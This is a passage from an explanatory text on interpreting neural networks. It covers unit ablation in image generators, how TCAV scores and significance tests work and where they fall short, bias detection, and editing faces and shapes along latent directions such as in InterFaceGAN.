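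Grant and colleagues found shifts of this kind with three common methods for intervening on language models. A shift is harmless if it doesn't affect what the later layers compute, but misleading if it activates a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Such a pathway can even produce the result the researcher expected.

Zero may be a fairly ordinary value for tree units, since they are probably almost inactive wherever there are no trees. The pictures also stay realistic after ablation, which is evidence against a serious malfunction but doesn't prove that the generator leaves out trees in the same way when it produces a treeless church without ablation. Insertion is riskier because, in the sky, it combines door units set to values typical of doors with 492 other units whose values are typical of sky. The failure to add doors there may therefore reveal little about how the generator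 normally places them.

### Compensation by other units

Ablation can also make units look less important than they are, because units in later layers can compensate for the loss. Other units in the same layer are unaffected, since they get their values from earlier layers. The evidence for this compensation comes mostly from language models.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) traces much of this compensation to counterweights, components that already oppose the main component in the intact network. Suppose a tree unit adds 10 to the amount of tree and a later unit responds by subtracting 4, leaving a total of 6. Ablating the tree unit also removes the subtraction, so the amount of tree falls by 6 instead of 10. The tree unit looks less important than it is, although nothing in the network has switched on to replace it.

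To test this in four language models, Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength $\lambda$ of the main component's signal from its normal value, 1, to its opposite, −1. They measured the contribution $E$ of each later component, which was close to a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here "own" is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the main component, and a counterweight has a negative $\gamma$. Of 81 components, 52 were clearly counterweights and 16 clearly reinforced the main signal. Setting a component to zero corresponds to a different $\lambda$ for each input, so ordinary ablation removes an uncontrolled amount of the signal.

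Other components may have little effect until the main ones are gone. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for such backups in language models by ablating a main set of components, then ranking the others by how much the effect of ablating each one grows. One could do the same for the conference rooms by ablating the 20 chair units and checking which remaining units then have the largest effect on chairs. Until then, the fact that the chairs only shrink is weak evidence about how much the 20 units contribute.

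### One model selects the units and scores them

The segmentation model helps to choose the tree units and then measures how many trees are left. Bau and colleagues score the ablations on random images, but using new images does not correct for the segmentation model's mistakes. If ablating some units made trees too blurry for that model to recognize, the optimization would favor those units and the final score would count the trees as removed. Trees are really gone in the published pictures, so this can't explain the whole effect, but it could still distort the percentages. A different segmentation model, or people counting trees, would provide an independent check. The artifact experiment is stronger in this respect, because people picked the units and other people judged the results.

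### Twenty units, one object

The interventions support a causal claim about groups of units. Ablating 20 tree units removed about half of the tree area, so trees probably don't depend on any one of those units alone. Besserve and colleagues argue that single units may be too small to have a meaning, since the activity of many units can be closely linked. They group channels by which parts of the image each one influences, then swap whole groups between images.

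A small group can nevertheless matter a great deal. In the classifier from the 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one hurt the recognition of ski resorts. The top four matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. These are the accuracies for telling ski resorts from other scenes, where guessing would give 50%:

| Units removed | Accuracy |
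|---|---:|
| None | 81.4% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% |
| 20 most important | 53.5% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% |

Removing the top 20 units lowered the network's accuracy across all 365 kinds of scene only slightly, from 53.3% to 52.6%. Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training images and measured accuracy on others, so the ranking was not fitted to the test images. The last row also shows that the network can still recognize the scene the units were ranked for fairly well when those 20 are the only units left in the layer. The generator experiments did not include a test like this. The closest was insertion, where the door units produced doors only in suitable surroundings.

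### Training a generator to have clearer units

One can also train a generator so that meaningful units form, rather than search for them after training. Li, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Generative Adversarial Networks*, did this with StyleGAN and BigGAN, using pictures of faces and no labels. They continued training an already trained generator with an extra term in the objective. The method sorts the units of one layer into groups with similar feature maps, and the extra term pushes each unit's feature map towards its group's average and away from the averages of the other groups. Another part of the term is meant to keep the images realistic.

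The layer's 512 units each ended up representing one of 11 visual concepts, such as the mouth, nose or hair. Every concept has more than one unit, with an average of about 47.

To test the groups, Li and colleagues swapped the feature maps for one part of the face between two generated images. Ten volunteers then picked which of four pictures the new part came from, so random guesses would be right 25% of the time. They saw 200 pairs of images for each part.

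| Method | Mouth | Eyes | Chin |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Modified StyleGAN | 83.6% | 63.7% | 81.7% |
| Modified BigGAN | 89.6% | 82.1% | 92.3% |
| Best earlier editing method | 56.0% | 45.4% | 46.4% |

The edits also stayed mostly within the intended region. When the modified StyleGAN swapped a mouth, the average squared change per pixel outside the mouth was 6% of the change inside it, compared with 19% for the best earlier method. These tests did not include the same swaps in the generators before the extra training, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from it.

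The extra term reduced image quality. FID rose from 12.86 to 18.81 for StyleGAN and from 41.81 to 56.74 for BigGAN, though the images were only 128 and 64 pixels across. The term restricts how the layer can arrange its information, and the arrangement easiest for people to read may not be the best for drawing faces.

In *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*, Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues (2025) add an interpretable component to an existing generator instead of training a new one. This works for GANs and for diffusion models, which produce an image by gradually removing noise. The paper reports an average improvement of about 25% over earlier work of this kind, with training 4 to 15 times faster. The readable concepts are in the added component, so the generator's own units don't need clear meanings.

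## How does TCAV test a concept chosen by the user?

Kim and colleagues built TCAV to explain classifiers. It estimates whether a classifier's score for a category, such as zebra, rises as the network's activations move toward a concept the user chose, such as stripes. You can find a vector for stripes in any network, including a generator, but measuring its effect this way requires a category score, which an image generator doesn't have.

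### From pictures of stripes to a vector

The network doesn't need a "striped" category, and the pictures can come from outside its training data. The user finds the vector in four steps:

1. Collect a positive set $P_C$, such as photographs of striped objects, and a negative set $N$ of random photographs. Together they form the probe dataset.
2. Choose a layer $l$, run every picture $x$ through the network, and record the layer's activations $f_l(x)$.
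3. Train a linear classifier to tell the activations of the two sets apart.
4. Take the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures, and scale it to length 1. This is the concept activation vector (CAV), $v_C^l$.

For a convolutional layer, $f_l(x)$ is a list of every value in every feature map. A layer with 512 units on a 14 by 14 grid gives 100,352 numbers per picture. With so many numbers and only a few dozen pictures, a linear classifier can almost always separate the two sets perfectly, even if neither set has anything to do with stripes. Its accuracy is therefore informative only on pictures that were not used to train it.

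Kim and colleagues measured the classifiers' accuracy on separate pictures. Classifiers for colors did well at every layer, while those for objects and people did better at later layers. High accuracy shows that a classifier can detect the concept from the layer's activations, but not that the network uses the concept to recognize zebras.

The TCAV paper also checks some vectors by sorting pictures by how closely their activations align with a CAV. When pictures of stripes were sorted by a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes. The vector had evidently picked up the clothes in the example photographs, an early sign that a CAV can capture more than its intended concept.

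### Sensitivity and the TCAV score

Let $h_{l,k}$ be the part of the network after layer $l$, which turns the activations into a score for category $k$. This score is a logit, the raw number that the network later converts into a probability. The sensitivity of the score to concept $C$ for one picture is

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \epsilon v_C^l) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l$$

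The gradient $\nabla h_{l,k}$ lists how fast the zebra score changes with each activation. Suppose a layer has two activations, the gradient is (2, −1) and the stripes CAV is (0.6, 0.8). The sensitivity is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, so a step of length 0.1 along the CAV raises the zebra score by about 0.04.

The TCAV score is the share of the category's pictures that have a positive sensitivity. If the category has $m$ pictures and $m_+$ of them have a positive sensitivity, then

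$$\text{TCAV score} = \frac{m_+}{m}$$

The TCAV score is the fraction of pictures whose sensitivity to the concept is positive, however large or small that sensitivity is. If five zebra pictures have sensitivities to stripes of 0.8, 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and −0.02, four of the five are positive and the score is 0.8. Sensitivities of 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and −5 also give 0.8, although their average is −0.99 and the average of the first set is 0.25. A score of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that stripes are responsible for 80% of the decision, or even that they have a large effect.

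Kim and colleagues mention that a measure could take the size of the sensitivities into account. *CEBaB* (2022), which compares ways of explaining language classifiers, does this by using their values directly.

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *$\alpha$-TCAV*, keep a score between 0 and 1 but replace the count with a smooth curve. They describe scores near 1, 0.5 and 0 as signs of a mostly positive, neutral and negative influence. The trouble with the count is that it jumps at zero, so a tiny error in the CAV can flip the vote of a picture whose sensitivity is close to zero. Their version averages $\Phi(\alpha S)$ over the pictures, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\alpha$ sets how steep the curve is. With $\alpha = 10$, the first set of zebras scores 0.79 and the second 0.43, because a sensitivity of 0.01 now counts as little more than half a vote. The curve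 still flattens out, so −5 counts no more than −0.5. (For a whole category, they set the steepness separately for each picture, based on how uncertain its sensitivity is.)

### Small steps and the choice of layer

A sensitivity describes the effect of adding a very small amount of stripes, which can differ from the effect of the stripes already in the picture. Suppose the zebra score is $\min(s, 1)$, where $s$ is the amount of stripes. For a picture with $s = 2$, adding slightly more stripes changes nothing, so the sensitivity is zero and the picture counts against the concept. Yet removing all the stripes would lower the zebra score from 1 to 0. In the university lecture *Concept-based explanations*, Chen, Covert and Lee (2022) list among the method's weaknesses that it relies on small changes and that its results depend on the layer.

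Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, tested both problems on images of lymph nodes. They raised the contrast of the cancerous tissue so that a classifier could learn to use contrast as a shortcut. Then they changed the contrast of each image by 3% and recorded how much the prediction changed. At an early layer, TCAV's sensitivities ranked the images no better than chance, with a correlation of −0.09 with the true ranking. An alternative that moves a fixed distance along the CAV and measures the resulting change in the prediction reached 0.85.

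TCAV did better at three later layers, where it put 68% to 70% of image pairs in the right order, but the alternative still did better, with 83% to 91%. These results are for single images, while Kim and colleagues designed the TCAV score for whole categories. The score could still be right when the ranking of images is poor, because it uses only the sign of each image's sensitivity to the concept.

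Pfau and colleagues also point out a different problem with layers near the output. If everything after layer $l$ is linear, the category score is $g \cdot a + b$ for activations $a$ and fixed weights $g$ and $b$. The gradient is then $g$ for every picture, so every picture has the same sensitivity, $g \cdot v_C^l$, and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. An extreme score near the output may therefore reflect only how simple the rest of the network is, although Kim and colleagues interpret scores there as evidence of a more direct influence on the prediction.

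### Comparing related concepts

CAVs for similar concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often point in similar directions. To tell them apart, a user can train the linear classifier on one concept against another instead of against random pictures. Kim and colleagues call the result a relative CAV. For example, the negative set for stripes can contain pictures of dots and mesh patterns.

The TCAV paper applied relative CAVs to two widely used image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. It found that red was important for fire engines, stripes for zebras and "female" for aprons. For dumbbells, arms mattered more than the other concepts tested, even though each concept was represented by only 30 pictures from a search engine. The apron result shows that TCAV can test a concept the network was not trained to recognize, in this case gender.

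A relative score ranks the concepts that the user supplies, so a concept can score high without helping the category. For example, Schnoor and colleagues describe a variant that takes the difference between the average activations of the two sets as the CAV. In this variant, before any scaling, the CAV for stripes against dots is the ordinary stripes CAV minus the ordinary dots CAV, provided both used the same random pictures. Its sensitivity is therefore the stripes sensitivity minus the dots sensitivity. If more stripes changed a category's score by −0.1 and more dots by −0.5, the relative sensitivity would be +0.4. If this held for every picture, stripes would get a relative score of 1 even though they lower the category's score.

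### Ruling out accidental vectors

Because any two sets of pictures produce a CAV, Kim and colleagues added a significance test. They keep the concept pictures and train the CAV again and again, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random pictures each time. Every CAV gives a TCAV score, and a two-sided t-test checks whether the average score $\bar{T}$ differs from 0.5:

$$t = \frac{\bar{T} - 0.5}{s / \sqrt{n}}$$

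Here $n$ is the number of scores and $s$ is their standard deviation. The value 0.5 represents a concept with no consistent effect, because a meaningless vector should be as likely to raise the category score as to lower it. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) uses the same baseline for a classifier that is insensitive to the concept. Kim and colleagues also halve the significance threshold because they make two comparisons (a Bonferroni correction).

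In the TCAV paper's zebra example, dots got a high score at one layer of GoogLeNet but failed the significance test. Among the CAVs that passed, stripes were consistently the most important concept.

Passing the test shows that the average score differs from 0.5, but the difference may be small. If 500 scores average 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.2, $t$ is about 3.4, which is clearly significant. With only 20 scores, $t$ would be about 0.7, which is not. Recent studies use far fewer runs than Kim and colleagues did. *E-TCAV* (2026), for example, uses 30 CAVs per concept. Later work has also found that some concepts pass the test even though they are probably unrelated to the category.

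### Captions with a known answer

An explanation is hard to check when nobody knows what the network uses. Kim and colleagues therefore trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image. For one network, every caption named the right object. For the other three, random words replaced a different share of the captions, up to 100%.

A network trained with reliable captions could learn to use the caption, the object, or both. To find out which, Kim and colleagues tested each network on pictures without captions. If accuracy stayed high, they concluded that the network relied on the object. They then computed one CAV from pictures of the object and another from captions surrounded by shuffled pixels.

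The TCAV scores followed the networks' accuracy on images without captions. For cabs, all four networks had high accuracy and a high score for the object. For cucumbers, accuracy and the object's score both rose as the captions became less reliable.

This is encouraging, but the published results cover only two categories and four networks, or eight comparisons, with none for zebras. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019), a follow-up by one of TCAV's creators, notes that the experiment gave no numerical measure of agreement. The accuracy test also only partly shows how much a network relies on captions. A network that can recognize a cucumber from either the object or the caption will do well without captions, even if it relies heavily on them when they are present. Testing it on cucumbers captioned "cab" would expose that reliance.

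In a larger test, Yang and Kim pasted cut-out dogs into pictures of ten kinds of scene and trained ten classifiers to recognize the scenes. In the first classifier's training set, only bamboo forests had dogs, so a dog always identified the scene. Each further training set added dogs to one more kind of scene, until all ten had them and a dog no longer helped identify the scene. Yang and Kim measured the dog's actual importance by how much accuracy dropped when they removed it, and TCAV tracked this more closely than the heatmap methods did.

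The ten classifiers fall into roughly two groups, so they test TCAV only coarsely. Removing the dog cut accuracy on bamboo forests by 14 to 21 percentage points in the first six, and the drop did not shrink steadily from one classifier to the next. In the last four, accuracy changed by at most 2 points. The experiment mostly shows that TCAV can separate classifiers that rely on the dog from those that don't.

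### Heatmaps, scores and people

The usual alternative to TCAV is a saliency map, a heatmap of the pixels that matter most to the network's output. Kim and colleagues asked 50 online workers to judge from such maps whether a network relied more on the object or on the caption. They used two kinds of saliency map and two networks, one trained with no caption noise and the other with 100% noise. In each task, a worker saw four pictures with their maps and rated the importance of the object and of the caption from 1 to 10.

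Workers using the maps gave the right answer 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. Whenever one kind of map led them to the right answer, the other kind did not.

These results are a serious problem for saliency maps, at least for this task. They are not evidence that people understand TCAV better, because the workers never saw a TCAV score. The comparison also favors TCAV because its user has already named "object" and "caption" as the two concepts to test, whereas a heatmap has to be useful without that information.

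In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, again including Kim, showed people TCAV scores. They trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and planted a false clue in one category: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. When the researchers tested for these specific clues, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but had trouble detecting the blur. When they tested only ordinary concepts, such as medical findings, they could not distinguish a faulty classifier's scores from those of a sound one.

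They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1, "definitely not", to 5, "definitely". These are the median ratings for a classifier that relied on a planted clue:

| What people saw | Not told about possible clues | Told about possible clues |
|---|---:|---:|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
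| Saliency maps | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 3 | 2 |

Only the people who saw TCAV scores and knew what to look for rejected the faulty classifier, and even they gave the sound classifier a median rating of just 3. TCAV therefore seems useful for confirming a suspicion someone already has. Its main attraction is that users can choose any concept, but this also means that TCAV will miss whatever they don't think to test.

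### Grading eye disease

Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to a classifier that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, from photographs of the retina. The grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe). For grade 4, the signs that doctors use for that grade had high TCAV scores, and an irrelevant sign had a low score.

At level 1, microaneurysms, the tiny bulges in blood vessels typical of this level, had a high score, but so did a sign labeled HMA, which is more typical of level 2. The classifier often graded level 1 eyes as level 2, and Kim and colleagues link this error to the high HMA score. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less weight for level 1.

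The HMA score is plausibly connected to the error but doesn't fully explain it. A high HMA score for level 1 means that a little more HMA usually raises the level 1 output. By itself, this should make the classifier mistake level 2 eyes for level 1, the reverse of the reported error. The explanation still works if HMA raises the level 2 output even more, but checking that requires the sizes of the two effects, which the TCAV score discards.

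In *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, Storås and Sundgaard (2024) repeated the exercise with public data and a different classifier. They used 45 positive and 45 negative images per concept, with 20 different negative sets for the significance test. Microaneurysms ranked highest for level 1, and the growth of new blood vessels ranked highest for level 4, the only level at which it occurs. Both results agree with the medical guidelines.

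For level 2, the top concept was a type of abnormal small vessel that doctors mainly associate with level 3. This is consistent with the classifier's errors, since it graded several level 3 eyes as level 2. But Storås and Sundgaard found that several images labeled level 2 did contain these vessels. The classifier may have learned the association from its training labels, in which case the score reflects a quirk of the data and not a fault in the model's reasoning. They compared the scores only with published guidelines and left feedback from eye specialists for future work. The most direct test of the explanation would be to reduce the influence of the suspicious sign and see whether the grading errors became less common, but neither study did this.

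## How are user-defined concept vectors used in generators?

A user can find a concept vector in a generator much as in TCAV, by fitting the linear boundary to latent vectors. But a generator has no category score to test the vector against, and the sensitivity of a single pixel to "stripes" is of little interest. Researchers therefore either choose a property of the output to measure and test whether the concept affects it, or add the vector to a latent vector and look at the new picture.

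The second use allows a check that classifiers lack, since anyone can see whether the new picture has more stripes.

Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, combined the two uses, with TCAV as their inspiration. They wanted to know whether a smile detector reacts to things other than smiles. They trained a Progressive GAN for faces, along with an encoder that estimates the latent vector of a real photograph. Then they fitted linear classifiers to the latent vectors of photographs with and without attributes such as "young" or "heavy makeup". For an attribute vector $d$, a generator $G$ and a smile detector $f$, they measured

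$$S = \mathbb{E}_z\big[f(G(z + d)) - f(G(z))\big]$$

If the detector gives a face 0.7 before the edit and 0.5 after it, that face contributes −0.2 to the average. Unlike a TCAV score, the average reflects the size of the effect and is measured over a full step rather than a tiny one.

A large value of $S$ may mean that the detector reacts to the attribute, which would be a bias, or that the vector also changed the mouth. Denton and colleagues made the second explanation less likely by using the same proportion of smiling faces in the positive and negative examples. They found several attributes that affected the smile score. Balancing works only for labeled attributes, so someone still has to look at the faces.

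### A boundary between young and old

The best-known method for steering a face generator with labels is InterFaceGAN, which Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*. It works as follows:

1. Train a network on labeled celebrity photographs to score pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses.
2. Generate 500,000 faces and score each one.
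3. For each attribute, keep the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest.
4. Fit a linear boundary to the latent vectors of 70% of these faces, and save the other 30% for testing.
5. Edit a face by moving its latent vector along $n$, the unit-length vector perpendicular to the boundary:

$$z' = z + \alpha n$$

These are the shares of Progressive GAN faces that fell on the correct side of each boundary, according to the scoring network:

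| Faces | Pose | Smile | Age | Gender | Eyeglasses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 6,000 saved faces with extreme scores | 100.0% | 96.9% | 97.9% | 98.7% | 95.6% |
| The 480,000 other faces | 90.3% | 78.5% | 75.3% | 84.2% | 80.1% |

The first row makes the boundaries look better than they are because it leaves out every face in the middle of an attribute's range. A middle-aged face, for example, may fall on either side of the age boundary, and the scoring network is least reliable on such faces. The second row more fairly measures how well a boundary predicts an attribute from a random latent vector.

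The boundary for pose comes from just two labels, left and right, but moving along its normal turns the head gradually and even produces profile views, which are scarce in the training photographs. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) still lists age and expression as standard targets for this kind of editing.

The random input has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, so $\alpha$ is the step size in standard deviations. A step of 3 moves an average face past about 99.9% of random faces on that attribute. Fewer than one latent vector in a million lies more than 5 units from a boundary through the center. Shen and colleagues found that faces moved more than about 5 units from the boundary no longer looked like the same person.

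If a concept has no existing classifier, people can label images by hand instead. Shen and colleagues marked 4,000 badly generated faces and fitted a boundary for image quality. Moving faces towards the good side of the boundary repaired some faults, though the evidence is a handful of examples. This method used a single direction in the latent space, whereas GAN Dissection made similar repairs by switching off units.

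In StyleGAN, the vectors also work well when applied to only some layers. In *InterFaceGAN*, the extended version of the work, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) moved faces along the gender direction in W space. On average, editing every layer changed the gender score by 0.45, and editing only layers 2 and 3 changed it by 0.44. Pose depended mostly on layers 0 and 1.

### Subtracting one direction from another

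Some of the five directions overlap. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 0 when they are perpendicular and 1 when they are the same. For Progressive GAN, Shen and colleagues compared these cosines with the correlations between the attribute scores of generated faces:

| Attributes | Cosine between directions | Correlation between scores |
|---|---:|---:|
| Age and gender | 0.49 | 0.42 |
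| Gender and eyeglasses | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Age and eyeglasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |

The positive directions are "old", "male" and "with glasses", so the figures reflect the many older men with glasses in the training photographs. The pose and smile directions are nearly perpendicular to the other directions.

The two columns should agree if the attributes are linear, with the score for attribute $i$ equal to $\lambda_i\, n_i \cdot z$. For an isotropic $z$ with variance 1, the covariance of two scores is $\lambda_1 \lambda_2\, (n_1 \cdot n_2)$, and dividing by their standard deviations leaves $n_1 \cdot n_2$, the cosine. The match is therefore good evidence that a linear model describes the scores. It isn't evidence that the scores are right, since both columns depend on the same scoring network.

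The overlap also affects edits. When Shen and colleagues moved Progressive GAN faces towards "old", the age score rose by 0.50 on average and the score for "male" rose by 0.35. Their remedy is to subtract from the first direction its projection onto the second:

$$n_1' = n_1 - (n_1 \cdot n_2)\, n_2$$

Suppose the age direction is (0.8, 0.6) and the gender direction is (0, 1). Their dot product is 0.6, so the new direction is (0.8, 0.6) − 0.6 × (0, 1) = (0.8, 0). Moving along it doesn't change the second coordinate, so the gender score stays the same.

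The new direction gives a weaker edit. If $c$ is the cosine between the original directions, a step of fixed length along the new one has only $\sqrt{1 - c^2}$ times the effect on the first attribute. This factor is 0.8 in the example. For the real age and gender directions it is about 0.87, so a user has to move about 15% further for the same amount of aging.

To protect several attributes, the method subtracts the original direction's projection onto the space spanned by those attributes' directions. Shen and colleagues used this to add glasses without changing age or gender, both of which the original direction had changed. However, the method protects only the attributes the user has thought to name. In one of these edits, the hair blended into the background, and they suggest training a background predictor and protecting the background as well.

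Subtraction doesn't help in W space because the directions for age and eyeglasses are already almost perpendicular, so the projection is close to zero. Making a face older can still add glasses. A perpendicular step could not add them if glasses depended linearly on $w$ and the boundary captured that dependence exactly, so at least one of these assumptions must be wrong. Shen and colleagues suspect that the linear boundaries are inaccurate because the distribution in W space is more complicated. Even so, large edits in W space were usually cleaner than the same edits in StyleGAN's random input space.

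A newer approach adjusts all the vectors at once. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, put the CAVs for many attributes into the rows of a matrix $C$ and train them together to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAV}} + \alpha\, \| CC^\top - I \|_F^2$$

The first term keeps each vector pointing towards its concept. The entries of $CC^\top$ are the cosines between pairs of vectors, so the second term penalizes any overlap, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. In image classifiers, most of the adjusted vectors separated their examples about as well as before, although some, such as "young", did so less well.

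When a necktie vector was added to an autoencoder's compressed representation of a face, the ordinary CAV added a mustache and eyeglasses along with the tie, while the adjusted one mostly added just the tie. The only evidence for this edit is a few pictures, and the result in W space is a warning that perpendicular vectors can still have overlapping effects. Some concepts also overlap by definition. Lipstick is a form of makeup, so it's not obvious that the lipstick and makeup vectors should be perpendicular.

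### Sporty cars and drag

Druc, Balu and colleagues (2022) applied the full TCAV procedure to car designs in *Concept Activation Vectors for Generating User-Defined 3D Shapes*. Their dataset contained 1,165 cars, each represented as a cloud of 6,146 points and labeled with a drag coefficient from a fluid simulation. They trained an autoencoder that compresses each car into 8 numbers. The half that reconstructs the car is a generator because it turns any list of 8 numbers into a shape.

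The concepts "sport" and "sedan" were each defined with 9 example cars. "Boxy" was defined with 30 random cuboids and "curvy" with 30 random ellipsoids, all with proportions similar to a car's. The negative set was usually 50 random cars.

To replace the missing category score, they trained a second network to predict drag from the 8 latent numbers. A TCAV score near 1 for cuboids would mean that making almost any car slightly boxier raises its predicted drag.

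The results mostly matched intuition. Less aerodynamic concepts raised predicted drag more often than streamlined ones, most clearly when the vector ran directly between ellipsoids and cuboids. The comparison of sports cars with sedans did not come out as expected. Druc and colleagues suggest that the sedans may be more aerodynamic than they had thought, or that the model represents this concept poorly.

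Drag is a useful test case because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Engineers could move a car along the sport vector, generate the new shape and run the fluid simulation on it. Druc and colleagues report no such simulations, so their scores describe what the second network, trained on fewer than 900 cars, predicts. Still, this test is possible with a generator, and there is no equivalent for a classifier's response to stripes.

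All the vectors passed a two-sided t-test, but the sport vector was still doubtful. When Druc and colleagues sorted the cars by how closely they matched it, the top results overlapped with those for ellipsoids. Retraining the vector gave more convincing sports cars. The test can show that a concept has a consistent effect on drag, but a user who wants to edit a car still has to check the particular vector.

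The edits also depended on the negative set. Moving a car away from "sedan" and towards "sport" made it wider and larger, while the vector that contrasted sports cars with random cars had a different effect. A user who types "sport" into a design tool would want to know which vector it uses.

In a simpler experiment with a known answer, Druc and colleagues generated ellipsoids with a bump of random height and computed a vector from the examples with the highest bumps. When all the ellipsoids had the same proportions, contrasting these examples with random ones was enough to control the bump. When the proportions varied too, they had to contrast high bumps with low ones to change the bump without changing the body. This makes sense because a small set of examples with high bumps may happen to differ from random shapes in its proportions, and a matching set with low bumps can reduce that difference.

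### From descriptions to directions

InterFaceGAN and TCAV both require the user to name a concept before looking for it. In *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space* (2021), Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues instead changed images first, asked people what had changed, and then worked out a direction for each word in the answers.

They used a BigGAN trained on scenes. A random direction tends to change many things at once, so they looked for unit-length directions $d$ that leave the activations of a chosen layer $\ell$ as unchanged as possible:

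$$d = \arg\min_{\|d\|=1} \| G_\ell(z + d) - G_\ell(z) \|^2$$

Here $G_\ell$ is the part of the generator up to that layer. They found 20 directions for each of 64 latent vectors, 1,280 in total, and applied each one to images of a cottage, a kitchen, a lake and a medina (an outdoor market). Online workers saw each image before and after the change and described the difference in their own words. The 5,120 descriptions contained 2,800 distinct concepts, of which 1,372 appeared more than once.

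A typical description mentions several things, such as snow, darkness and cold. Schwettmann and colleagues assume that the direction behind a description is roughly the sum of one direction per word. If each row of $D$ is a direction and each row of $W$ marks the words people used for it, the word directions are the rows of the matrix $E$ that minimizes

$$\| WE - D \|_F^2 + \lambda \| E \|_F^2$$

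Suppose people describe the direction (1, 1) as "snow, dark" and (1, 0) as just "snow". With no penalty ($\lambda = 0$), the regression separates the two words, giving (1, 0) for snow and (0, 1) for dark.

But Schwettmann and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 100, and a large penalty weakens this separation. In the example, snow would point almost exactly along (2, 1) and dark along (1, 1), which are the sums of the directions described with each word. The same should be true of any word that appears far fewer than 100 times. Words that people often use together, such as "snow" and "cold", will then have similar directions.

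To test the vocabulary, new sets of workers saw an original image and four edited versions, and picked the edit that matched a given word. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

| Test | Kitchen | Lake | Medina | Cottage | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| New latent vectors, same kind of scene | 60% | 76% | 62% | 64% | 66% |
| A different kind of scene | 37% | 39% | 43% | 37% | 39% |
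| Two concepts combined | 40% | 44% | 51% | 41% | 44% |

The first row is a good result because workers could recognize changes that other people had named, in images not used to find the directions, and did better than chance on 94% of the concepts. But most of this success did not transfer to other scenes. The average across scenes was only 39%, although the paper states that people still recognized the concept a majority of the time. Some failures are unsurprising because the concept doesn't fit the new scene, such as kitchen appliances at a lake. Others involved concepts that people had used for both scenes, so the directions are part of the problem.

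The average of 44% for combined concepts doesn't establish that both concepts were visible. One of the three wrong answers shared the first concept with the correct image, and another shared the second. Someone who could recognize only the first concept would narrow the choice to two images and guess correctly half the time.

The study also compared its layer-based starting directions with GANSpace's and with random ones, using 600 of each. Ten workers per direction described the change, and a language model measured how similar their descriptions were in meaning. The layer-based directions scored 0.393, the random ones 0.375 and GANSpace's 0.343. On a measure of exact wording, the layer-based directions did worst and the random ones best. The differences are small, and the test used raw components rather than the edits that GANSpace's users select and name. But the results don't support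 the idea that different people will describe a principal component in the same way.

### Who grades the edit?

A successful edit shows that moving along the vector changes the output in a way that a grader recognizes as the concept. The strength of this evidence depends on the grader. In InterFaceGAN, the network that labels the faces used to define a direction also scores the edited faces. Zhou's procedure for checking about a hundred boundaries also uses a single attribute predictor for both steps.

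Suppose a face's latent vector has two independent coordinates with equal spread, one for wrinkles and one for glasses. An age classifier was trained on photographs in which older people often wear glasses, and its score is 0.6 × wrinkles + 0.8 × glasses. A boundary fitted to the classifier's labels has the normal (0.6, 0.8), so moving in that direction adds more glasses than wrinkles. A step of length 1 in that direction raises the age score by 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, while a step of the same length along (1, 0), which adds only wrinkles, raises it by 0.6.

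The biased direction gets the highest possible test score for a direction of its length, and it beats the one a person would probably prefer. Scoring other attributes can expose the problem, but only if the classifier for glasses doesn't have a matching bias.

One improvement is to grade edits with different classifiers. Kulkarni and colleagues trained separate, more accurate classifiers to grade the edits made by their added component. They edited generated images that lacked a concept and counted how many then had it. For a StyleGAN2 model of faces, the success rate was 40% when the component was trained on labels from trained attribute classifiers, and 21% when the labels came from CLIP, which was given no examples. If CLIP had also graded the edits, much of this gap might have gone unnoticed.

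A second classifier can still share the first one's biases if both learned from similar labels, so Kulkarni and colleagues also asked people. For three versions of the method, these are the shares of edited faces that had the intended attribute:

| Version | Smiling, by classifier | Smiling, by people | Female, by classifier | Female, by people |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Changing the concept values directly | 66% | 77% | 17% | 18% |
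| Searching for a small change to the latent vector | 77% | 79% | 43% | 42% |
| The same search with a simpler component | 77% | 77% | 27% | 20% |

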